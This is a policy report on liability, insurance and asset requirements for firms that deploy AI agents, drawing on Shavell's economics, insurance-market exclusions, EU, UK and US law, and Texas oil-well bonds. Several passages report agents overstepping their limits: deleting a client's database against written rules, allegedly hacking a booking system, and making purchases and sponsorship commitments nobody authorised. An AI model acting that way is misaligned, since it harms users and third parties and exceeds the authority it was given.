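Asset requirements exclude firms that have too few assets, including some of the cheapest producers. In Shavell's model, a requirement also reduces supply and raises the market price. Firms that already meet the requirement can then charge more without changing what they do, so a large deployer has a reason to support the rule whether or not it improves safety.

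Compulsory insurance has a similar effect if part of its cost is fixed. A $12,000 inspection would take more than a quarter of what the example firm earns from its agent. If one such inspection could cover ten of these agents at a larger firm, that firm would spend less than 3% of what it earns from them.

But having no requirement favours firms that can't pay. The $200,000 firm runs its agent carelessly and expects to pay $2,000 a year. A rival with $5 million takes care and expects to pay $35,000 a year, including its liability. The poorer firm can undercut the safer one by up to $33,000 a year because strangers bear most of its risk. Shavell finds that when the victims are strangers, prices are too low and output is too high without a requirement, so some of the price rise from a mandate is a correction. When the victims are customers who understand the risk, their own caution already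 corrects this, so the complaint about small firms is much stronger.

### Insurance as a spur to adoption

Firms may also guarantee their agents' work voluntarily because customers will pay for it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the ability to guarantee an agent's work to become valuable as the work itself becomes cheap. They call the business of selling such guarantees "Liability-as-a-Service". This resembles Shavell's argument about disclosure, since a seller that can honour a guarantee has good reason to advertise it. But they warn that a firm can profit from agents whose work nobody has checked while others carry the risk, and they want liability rules that make firms bear rare, large losses.

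Allen's September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies treats insurance as a way to speed up the use of AI. Many companies regard an activity they can't insure as almost forbidden, so insurers that refuse to cover AI slow its adoption. Demand for cover seems strong. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries and found that more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

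The difficulty is the supply of insurance. The Geneva Association also assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability and found that it failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its client. Allen contrasts the American market with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that made AI a priority for specialised insurance.

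Allen makes four proposals, none of which would force a deployer to insure. The first is a national database of AI incidents, because insurers have too few records of losses to set prices. Firms would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from enforcement. This arrangement is based on an American scheme through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. A separate law would require firms to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

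The second is a working group of federal and state officials to examine the AI exclusions that insurers are adding to their policies. It would recommend how broad the exclusions should be and identify the resulting gaps in cover. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each line of insurance covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar duty for cyber risks from 2019. Allen expects some insurers to respond by excluding AI, but argues that buyers who know about a gap will demand a product that fills it.

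The third proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after insurers and the AI industry had paid large sums themselves. The fourth is for governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers do not have to rely only on their clients' word. The nonprofit Fathom developed the model for these organisations and also funded Allen's research.

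The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs such help. According to Allen, they argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that specialised cover will develop as cyber insurance did. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and that his proposals would shorten the wait.

His proposals would help firms that want insurance but can't find it more than firms that don't want it. They could still be a sensible first step towards a mandate, which would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

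### Exclusions in standard policies

Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, new ISO forms came into effect that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover everyday claims such as injuries on a firm's premises. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of the forms:

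| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big I, the exclusion forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition even if the harm comes from an action it takes. The exclusion may change little for deleted data, because ISO had already removed many digital losses from standard general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s.

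The exclusions have spread quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Nearly all involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry.

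State regulators have rarely objected to the filings. Allen puts the approval rate above 80%. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* puts it at just over 41%, with fewer than 1% of filings rejected. The difference may come mainly from how each source counts undecided filings.

Insurers don't always use approved exclusions. AIG obtained permission to use one but said it had no plans to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back because broad exclusions make their policies harder to sell.

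The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen objects that a firm could lose its cover just because a claimant mentions AI in the complaint. A claimant who wants to be paid has good reason not to mention AI, but it may be impossible to describe an agent's mistake without doing so.

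Older policies may still cover agents by accident. Rosanes reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is under policies that neither include nor exclude them. The estimate comes from a July 2026 report led by Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which benefits if firms doubt their existing cover. This makes voluntary insurance hard to rely on, because neither firms nor insurers know whether these policies cover agents until someone makes a claim. The accidental cover may also end, since Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions aimed specifically at agents.

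### Policies written for agents

A small market in stand-alone AI insurance has developed alongside the exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has given one of the most detailed descriptions of cover for agents. Its new policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027 and pays out after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, producing unsafe output or being manipulated by an outsider.

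Cowbell's policy can pay for the insured firm's own losses, such as misdirected funds it can't recover or the bill from an agent stuck in a loop. It can also pay claims by others for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. Cowbell's announcement gave no limits or exclusions.

If PocketOS had held this policy, the deletion would probably have counted as an AI Incident, because the agent broke its written rules. It's less clear whether the policy would have compensated the rental firms. They lost bookings and working time, and the announcement does not list purely financial losses among the third-party claims the policy covers.

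Harbor, a company that launched in October 2026 with $10 million in funding, combines insurance with control over the agent. Its software checks each of an agent's decisions against the client's rules and blocks those that break them, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Harbor then insures the remaining risk, though it has not announced the terms. This comes close to tying permissions to financial backing by private contract. If the insurer makes the rules a condition of cover, the client gives its agent fewer permissions in return for insurance, without a law requiring it.

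Other products differ widely in what they cover. Armilla AI (2026) announced its current limit in January, and Cowbell has published the limit for Prime One, a separate cyber policy. The other details below come from Allen's paper. A dash marks a figure that appears in neither the announcements nor the paper.

| Product | What it covers | Highest limit | Intended buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million | Organisations that use AI, including agents |
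| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | $50 million | Firms whose agents pass its certification |
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | – | Firms with a defined AI system to test |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | – | Medium-sized and large firms |
| AXA XL endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | – | Firms with their own generative models |
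| Cowbell Prime One | Cyber incidents, including those involving AI | $10 million | Firms with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue |

These limits would cover the $5 million loss in the worked example, but a small deployer may not qualify. AXA XL excludes firms that use someone else's model through a service such as ChatGPT, which is how most small businesses use AI. The limits are also far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

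GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the AIUC-led report, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. Until then, many firms will run agents with little or no cover.

### What European and British law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom requires deployers of AI agents in general to hold insurance, a bond or a reserve. The European Parliament proposed a similar requirement in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission for a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to insure. "Operator" included whoever controlled and benefited from the system's use, which would usually mean the deployer. Liability would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial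 losses. An annex would have listed the high-risk systems, so the operator of an ordinary office agent would have needed insurance only if the agent was on that list.

The Commission chose a milder approach. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a system had caused their loss. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it that July.

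The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and treats software, including AI, as a product. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The directive covers the destruction of personal data but excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position could not use it. It also doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states can choose whether to compensate victims through a national scheme. Allen cites the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, who expects the new directive to be nearly as ineffective as the old one.

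The law is much stricter about automated vehicles. The United Kingdom requires drivers to have insurance, and its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 extends that system to cars that drive themselves. If such a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the company responsible for a self-driving system to be of good financial standing.

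California requires a manufacturer to have $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance before it tests or deploys autonomous vehicles on public roads. This is a conventional financial responsibility requirement applied to an AI system. The statute requires the same amount regardless of fleet size.

Both places could build on existing vehicle registration and permits, which the authorities use to identify who is responsible for each car. Nobody registers ordinary AI agents, and a firm can start a hundred in an afternoon. A similar rule for agents would first need a way to identify who is running them.

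### What American law requires

Published accounts of the main American AI bills mention no duty for deployers to hold insurance, a bond or a reserve. The bills deal mostly with developers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would require large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report serious incidents (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced the oversight parts in July as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

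Other proposals, like the CLAIM Act, would make it easier to sue. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against both developers and deployers. If the deployer has no money, a claimant may still be able to recover a good deal from the developer.

The states follow a similar pattern. As of August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed enacted laws on developers and deployers in Illinois, New York and Virginia. Allen says Illinois and New York require the most advanced developers to undergo outside audits, and describes a Virginia study of independent verification. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some pending bills would treat AI as a product or make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would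 protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

Some bills would weaken the liability that voluntary insurance depends on. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a bill introduced in February 2026 that would protect the most advanced developers from certain claims over catastrophes, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. An Ohio bill would presume that a company was not liable for harms within a category of risk that a licensed organisation had verified.

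Federal policy has moved both toward and away from AI liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials from the president's AI task force recommended easing liability a month later to encourage disclosure. Disclosure would help customers and insurers judge risk. But every exemption from liability also weakens a firm's financial reason to take care and to insure, so anyone who opposes a mandate because court-imposed liability is enough has to oppose most of these exemptions too.

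### Who buys voluntary cover

Voluntary insurance mainly attracts firms with assets to protect, because a judgment-proof firm's cover mostly benefits its victims. Insurers also look for larger clients. Testudo and Cowbell's Prime One target medium-sized and large companies, and Harbor works with banks, insurers and other regulated businesses. The Geneva Association's survey has the same bias, because a company with someone in charge of buying insurance usually has assets to protect. We can therefore infer little from its 90% figure about a two-person firm that rents an agent by the month.

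Some poor firms will buy cover anyway. Cowbell's new policy is meant for smaller businesses, and a firm might buy it to protect its own bank account and get liability cover as part of the package. A large client might also refuse to sign a contract without proof of insurance. But a firm with few assets and no such clients has little reason to buy insurance, and liability does least to discourage carelessness in firms like this.

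## The case for safety rules and developer liability instead

A government can make a poor firm careful without checking the firm's assets. It can require the firm to take specific precautions, or it can hold a richer party, such as the developer, liable for the harm. Supporters of these approaches think a deployer's ability to pay is the wrong test of what its agent should be allowed to do.

### Wealth is not safety

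An asset requirement selects firms by what they own, and some careful firms own very little. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical firm with $200,000 in assets buys the $15,000 of precautions out of conscience, although they save the firm only $1,200. The firm's agent then causes $20,000 a year in expected harm, while the agent of a careless firm with $5 million causes $50,000. A $5 million asset requirement would admit the careless firm and bar the careful one.

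Defenders of the requirement can reply that the richer firm probably won't be careless because it would have to pay for the whole loss, but this depends on victims suing. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) multiplies the firm's expected liability by the chance of a lawsuit. In the worked example, a firm with $5 million passes the asset test but stops taking care if its victims sue less than half the time.

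Ignorance has the same effect. Crane would have known no more about his token's powers if PocketOS had been worth $50 million.

These cases show that an asset test can exclude careful firms and admit careless ones, though it could still be right on average. If firms with little to lose are usually more careless, as Shavell's models predict, the test will exclude more careless firms than careful ones. The objection is strongest where someone can check a firm's precautions directly at a reasonable cost, because then no one has to guess at them from its balance sheet.

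### Harms that money does not undo

In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested a game to a child that could have caused a lethal electric shock. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) lists this among the early harms and near misses of increasingly autonomous systems. Amazon could have paid any damages a court was likely to award, but money would not have reversed a death, and it cannot make a leaked medical record secret again.

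This is a good argument against treating financial backing as a full remedy, but a weaker one against using it as a deterrent. A company that expects to pay heavily for a death has a reason to prevent one, even though paying would not undo the death.

Deterrence fails when courts undervalue the harm. If a privacy breach does $1,000 of damage to each victim but a court would award $100, the firm has to consider only the $100. Requiring the firm to hold more assets won't help, because courts won't order it to pay them out. Lawmakers have to raise the damages for such harms or restrict the actions that cause them.

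### Forbidding the action

A safety rule can limit harm directly, for example by requiring hosting companies to keep deleted data recoverable for 48 hours, as Railway already did for deletions made through its dashboard. That would probably have saved PocketOS's bookings regardless of the company's assets. A regulator would also have to check only the hosts, not their thousands of customers.

Suppose the law in the worked example orders deployers to take the $15,000 of precautions. The $200,000 firm complies, expects to pay $800 a year in damages and keeps $29,200 of its $45,000 gain. Society gets the $10,000 that careful deployment is worth. Compulsory insurance requires $5 million of backing and achieves the same result only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is.

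However, the rule does not stop firms that should not run the agent at all. A firm that gains $20,000 a year from the agent will comply with the rule and run it, because its own costs are only $15,800. Including the harm to outsiders, the total cost is $35,000, so society loses $15,000 a year.

Strict liability discourages such firms if they can pay, because they are liable for all the harm they cause. Shavell (2024) adds that it encourages precautions whose need is hard to prove in court. Under a negligence rule, a firm might keep using an old crane because a victim would struggle to show that the firm clearly needed a new one. A regulator has a similar problem because it can enforce only precautions it can describe and check.

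### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

He argues that regulators can learn about technical hazards more easily than about everyday accidents. A homeowner knows far better than any official whether a tree in the garden might fall on the neighbour's garage. But the right way to pasteurise milk is much the same everywhere, and a regulator can learn it fairly easily.

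Agents combine the two kinds of risk. A deployer knows what data it holds and who depends on it, but may know little about how often a particular model does something destructive. Shavell's 1983 model covers this case by splitting the harm into a part only the firm knows and a part only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the part they don't know, they take too little care even when they could pay for all the harm, and a safety standard can correct this. Telling firms the true figure would be simpler, but Shavell notes that technical information can be hard to convey.

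Regulators probably don't know this part of the risk for a newly released model, and the developer is more likely to. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could ensure the safety of the most advanced systems. This argument is about building models, so it has less force against rules for deploying them. Engineers already know that narrow credentials and separate backups prevent or limit many losses.

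Judged by ability to pay, regulation is better suited to small deployers, which have too little to lose for liability to deter them, while liability is better suited to the largest developers, at least for losses of millions of dollars.

Shavell expects few lawsuits when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears only after many years, or when it is spread so thinly that no single victim would gain by suing. An agent's logs can make its harms easier to trace than, say, those of a polluted river. Courts can also sometimes infer fault from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

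Small, scattered harms are harder to deal with. Axios also describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Hardly anyone would sue over a missed class, so if thousands of agents behaved this way, ordinary lawsuits would do little to stop them.

The last factor, running costs, favours liability. A regulator has to check firms whether or not they cause harm, while a court examines only those that do. Shavell (2013) shows in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that examining fewer firms also lets courts look at each case more closely than a regulator would.

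Suppose 1,000 firms each run the example agent carefully. Inspecting them all at $12,000 each would cost $12 million a year. With a 0.4% risk, about four would have an accident, and four trials at $250,000 each would cost $1 million. Regulation could get close to that $1 million only with cheap automatic checks, or if a few hosting companies enforced the rule for everyone.

The factors favour different systems for different agents. Rules make most sense for standard precautions by small deployers, especially precautions that software can check. When a decision depends on facts only the firm knows, liability makes more sense, provided that someone who can pay for the harm is liable.

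### Making the developer answer

Extended liability would make the developer pay whatever part of the damages its customers could not. If the firm with $200,000 caused the $5 million loss, the developer would owe the remaining $4.8 million.

Besides providing money, this would give the developer a reason to make the model safer for every customer. Suppose a change to the model cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.4% for each of 1,000 such firms. The change would prevent $30 million a year in expected harm, but no single small deployer would pay for it. If it cost less than $15 million a year, it would also be cheaper than having every firm buy its own precautions.

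Economists have studied a similar arrangement in which banks are liable for pollution by the firms they lend to. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that this liability can make accidents more frequent. In his model, the lender cannot see how much care the firm takes, and it charges more for the loan to cover the damages it might owe. The firm pays this extra charge only if it avoids an accident, because an accident bankrupts it. The firm therefore has less reason to be careful, since avoiding an accident becomes less profitable while having one costs the owner no more than before.

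Partial liability works best in Pitchford's model. It limits the extra charge but leaves victims less than fully compensated. A minimum equity requirement, which makes owners put their own money into the firm, prevents accidents equally well, although the lender may then contribute less to victims' compensation. Pitchford's analysis therefore gives some support to both asset requirements and extended liability.

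A developer would pass on the cost in the same way, through its fees. If it could not tell careful customers from careless ones, it might add about $48,000 a year to the example firm's bill. A firm whose agent earned $60,000 would pay the higher fee, and taking care would then save it about $900 a year instead of $1,200. Pitchford's effect is small here, because the firm would not have spent $15,000 on care either way. The greater loss is that a firm whose agent earned $45,000 would give it up, as it would with an insurer that can't tell how careful its customers are.

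If the developer could see customers' precautions, it could charge careful customers about $19,200 instead. Taking care would then be worth the cost to them, as it is when an insurer can see their precautions. Boyer and Laffont (1995) reach a similar conclusion about banks in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*. Full liability is best when the bank knows everything relevant about the firm. When the bank cannot see the firm's profits, full liability leads it to lend too little. When it cannot see the firm's precautions, it may not find it worthwhile to reward the firm for taking them. Partial liability does better in both cases, but it doesn't solve the second problem for projects with low profits, because the bank may refuse to finance them.

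A developer is well placed to watch what its model does, but it can't normally see whether a customer keeps a separate backup or leaves a powerful token in an unrelated file. It could make such precautions a condition of service and ask for proof. The leading developers have ample money and bargaining power, and Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that the harmful effect of lender liability is weaker when creditors have both.

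Liable developers might ask what each customer owns. Boyer and Laffont argue, against Pitchford's model, that a liable lender has a reason to look for owners rich enough to cover an accident. A liable developer would have the same reason, since it could recover from a customer only what the customer has. It might reserve the most dangerous permissions for wealthy customers, which would reintroduce the asset test through private contracts.

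### Supervision and capital

The rule for when a connected party becomes liable matters a great deal. CERCLA, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, exempts lenders that hold property only as security and take no part in managing it. Boyer and Laffont describe how, in *US v. Mirabile*, two lenders escaped liability while a third, Mellon Bank, which had supervised the polluting business more closely, faced it. Later, in *US v. Fleet Factors*, the court held that a lender's ability to influence the firm's management could be enough to make it liable.

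Such a test could discourage the supervision that extended liability is supposed to produce. If monitoring customers' agents made developers liable, their safest legal course would be not to monitor. A law that made them liable whether or not they monitored would avoid this problem. The threat of liability increased scrutiny in lending. *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* describes many industries in which firms could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit and accepting numerous conditions.

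Boyd and Ingberman (1997), in *The search for deep pockets*, emphasise that connected parties may also reduce their own capital to limit their exposure to liability. According to Shavell's summary, this can make their ordinary business less efficient, so partial liability may again be better than full liability.

A developer could limit its liability by selling agents through a subsidiary with few assets, or by leaving sales to small resellers. It could not easily run its whole business through such companies, because training advanced models takes enormous capital. The law would therefore have to hold liable both the company that builds the model and the one that sells access to it.

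### Proposals for developer liability

Weil proposes strict liability for the developers of the most advanced systems. American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks courts should also treat the creation of powerful systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous.

Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone then got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam. Weil argues that the standard tests may not be good enough, and that developers will look for better ones only if they have to pay for harm whether or not they were negligent.

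He accepts that liability gives developers little reason to fund safety research that benefits their rivals, and that it cannot easily deal with harms that have long and complicated causes. For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages after near misses, with government approval of models as a possible backstop.

Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Even a court that accepted Weil's comparison with dynamite might treat a deleted booking database as an ordinary software failure. Weil's proposal is aimed at the dangers of the most advanced models, and it might not help the car rental firms.

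Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less definite. He compares three policies: liability for harm, immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and compensation funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault. He calls for more work on combining them. One of his examples supports strict liability. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards to prevent this. If an agent can do harm despite reasonable design, a victim who has to prove negligence may get nothing.

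*Acting with AI* would divide responsibility according to how the harm came about. If an agent departs from its task without checking with the user, the developer may be liable, by analogy with defective products and with employees who pursue their own business instead of their employer's. If the user and the agent planned the work together, more depends on what the user authorised.

In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), although he had authorised it only to arrange access. The record of their exchanges would be the main evidence. PocketOS's agent also strayed from its task, which would support a claim against the developer, but Crane's powerful token would complicate that claim.

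Legislators have mostly taken smaller steps. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but it doesn't specify how to divide damages among them. The proposed AI LEAD and CLAIM Acts go further towards developer liability, and either could help victims when the deployer can't pay.

### Combining rules with financial backing

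Defenders of financial backing reply that regulators may know less than insurers, and that regulated firms may win over their regulator. Shavell's 2005 model of insurance requirements assumes that insurers can sometimes monitor care when the state can't, because they may have more expertise. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares regulation that firms can influence with liability extended to lenders or insurers. Either can be better, depending on factors such as the cost of precautions, the size of the damage and how biased the regulator becomes.

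The other reply is that a government can use both safety rules and liability. Shavell's 1983 model shows when this is better than using one alone. In his numerical example, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous. If it relies on a safety standard alone, its best option is to make every firm spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones.

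| Each firm's assets and chance of being sued | Better policy if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the combination works better than either policy alone. The regulator can set a lower standard, which wastes less of the safer firms' money, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the minimum. In the last case, firms have so little at stake that none would go beyond the standard, so liability adds nothing. Liability alone is enough only if firms can pay in full, victims always sue and firms understand the risk.

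Combining safety rules with liability works only if a firm that follows the rules can still be held liable. Shavell notes that this is the general legal principle. Proposals to give companies immunity in return for audits or certification would weaken the combination, because a certified firm would have less reason to do more than the minimum.

The $200,000 deployer is like the firms in the last row. Liability gives it no reason to take care, so only a safety rule can make it do so. Requiring financial backing changes this by putting more money at stake. It also addresses whether the firm should run the agent at all, a question Shavell's 1983 model leaves out.

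Suppose the law requires both the $15,000 of precautions and $5 million in combined assets and insurance. An insurer that can't observe how careful a firm is could still charge it the rate for a careful firm if it trusted the regulator to enforce the precautions. The firm's total cost would then be $35,000, which is also the true cost to society.

| Policy | Firm gaining $45,000 | Firm gaining $20,000 |
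|---|---|---|
| Safety rule alone | Runs the agent carefully; society gains $10,000 | Runs the agent carefully; society loses $15,000 |
| Insurance alone, insurer cannot see care | Gives up a useful agent | Stays out |
| Both | Runs the agent carefully; society gains $10,000 | Stays out |

The rule prevents the carelessness that insurance would otherwise encourage, and the premium keeps out firms whose agents aren't worth the risk. But the table leaves out the cost of enforcement. If checking the precautions cost more than $10,000 a year per firm, that cost would exceed the value of careful deployment.

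## Whether financial requirements have reduced harm in other fields

American governments have for decades required drivers, oil producers and petrol stations to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause. Economists have measured some of the results, which offer evidence of how well financial requirements work in practice that models and a hypothetical firm can't provide.

A financial requirement can have three separate effects. Risky firms may give up the activity, the remaining firms may take more care, and victims may recover more of their losses. A lower accident rate doesn't show that firms became more careful, because the rate also falls when careless firms leave. Suppose 80 careful firms each have a 0.4% chance of an accident in a year and 20 careless firms each have a 1% chance. The average is 0.52%. If the careless firms leave, the average falls to 0.4%, a drop of almost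 a quarter, even though the remaining firms take no more care than before. The victims of the remaining accidents may not recover any more of their losses either.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

The case for a financial requirement assumes that limited assets affect who carries out dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in American industries where workers' exposure to a hazard can cause disease many years later. A large company that fears claims over these diseases can hand the dangerous stage of production to a small separate corporation, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

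Liability rules changed in the early 1970s in ways that gave companies more reason to shed hazardous work. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the change to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that companies might be doing so on a significant scale.

However, a count of new firms doesn't show where their work came from. If liability raises large producers' costs, prices may rise and attract well-funded newcomers that don't intend to avoid claims. The count could therefore go up even if no firms were set up to avoid liability.

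*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares states with different hazardous waste laws and reaches a more cautious conclusion. After allowing for the possibility that pollution itself influences which states adopt strict liability, it finds that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. Together, the two studies give moderate support to the idea that liability pushes dangerous work towards firms that can't pay for the harm it causes.

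### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

A June 2001 Texas law offers a more direct test of a financial requirement. It required all oil and gas producers to post a bond, starting in March 2002. An operator is supposed to plug a well at the end of its life so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state may have to pay to plug it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's records to study the law's effects.

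Producers had to meet the bond requirement when they next renewed their annual licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had assigned each producer a renewal month that the producer could not change. Boomhower could therefore use the year-long rollout to compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

Many of these businesses were tiny. A fifth of them had revenue below about $27,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that the smallest were by far the most likely to leave:

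| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Producers in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule, did not leave in a similar wave, so a fall in oil prices or another national shock is an unlikely explanation.

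The wells often stayed in use under new operators. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% in the years around it. Of their best leases, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

Departing producers orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

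The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% when the requirement took effect for them. Statewide output fell by a much smaller percentage because larger firms took over most of the production that the smaller ones gave up. The lost production was mainly high-cost, and Boomhower suggests that some of it may have cost society more than it was worth. The exclusion of useful firms, which Shavell worried about, therefore seems to have been a fairly minor problem in this case.

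The evidence on orphan wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and don't show whether small firms caused the improvement. Using Louisiana as a comparison also reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. The figures for both blowouts and violations compare the periods before and after June 2001, when the law passed, but no producer needed the new bond until March 2002. Producers may have prepared early, but something else could have changed that summer. Boomhower found that the Commission's other new rules from 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

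It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from greater care. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that the price of cover depended partly on a driller's safety record, which would have rewarded care, but also that the small drillers with the worst records left the market and many others cut production. Violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which is consistent with either greater care or these exits and production cuts.

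### Bonds that cost less than the clean-up

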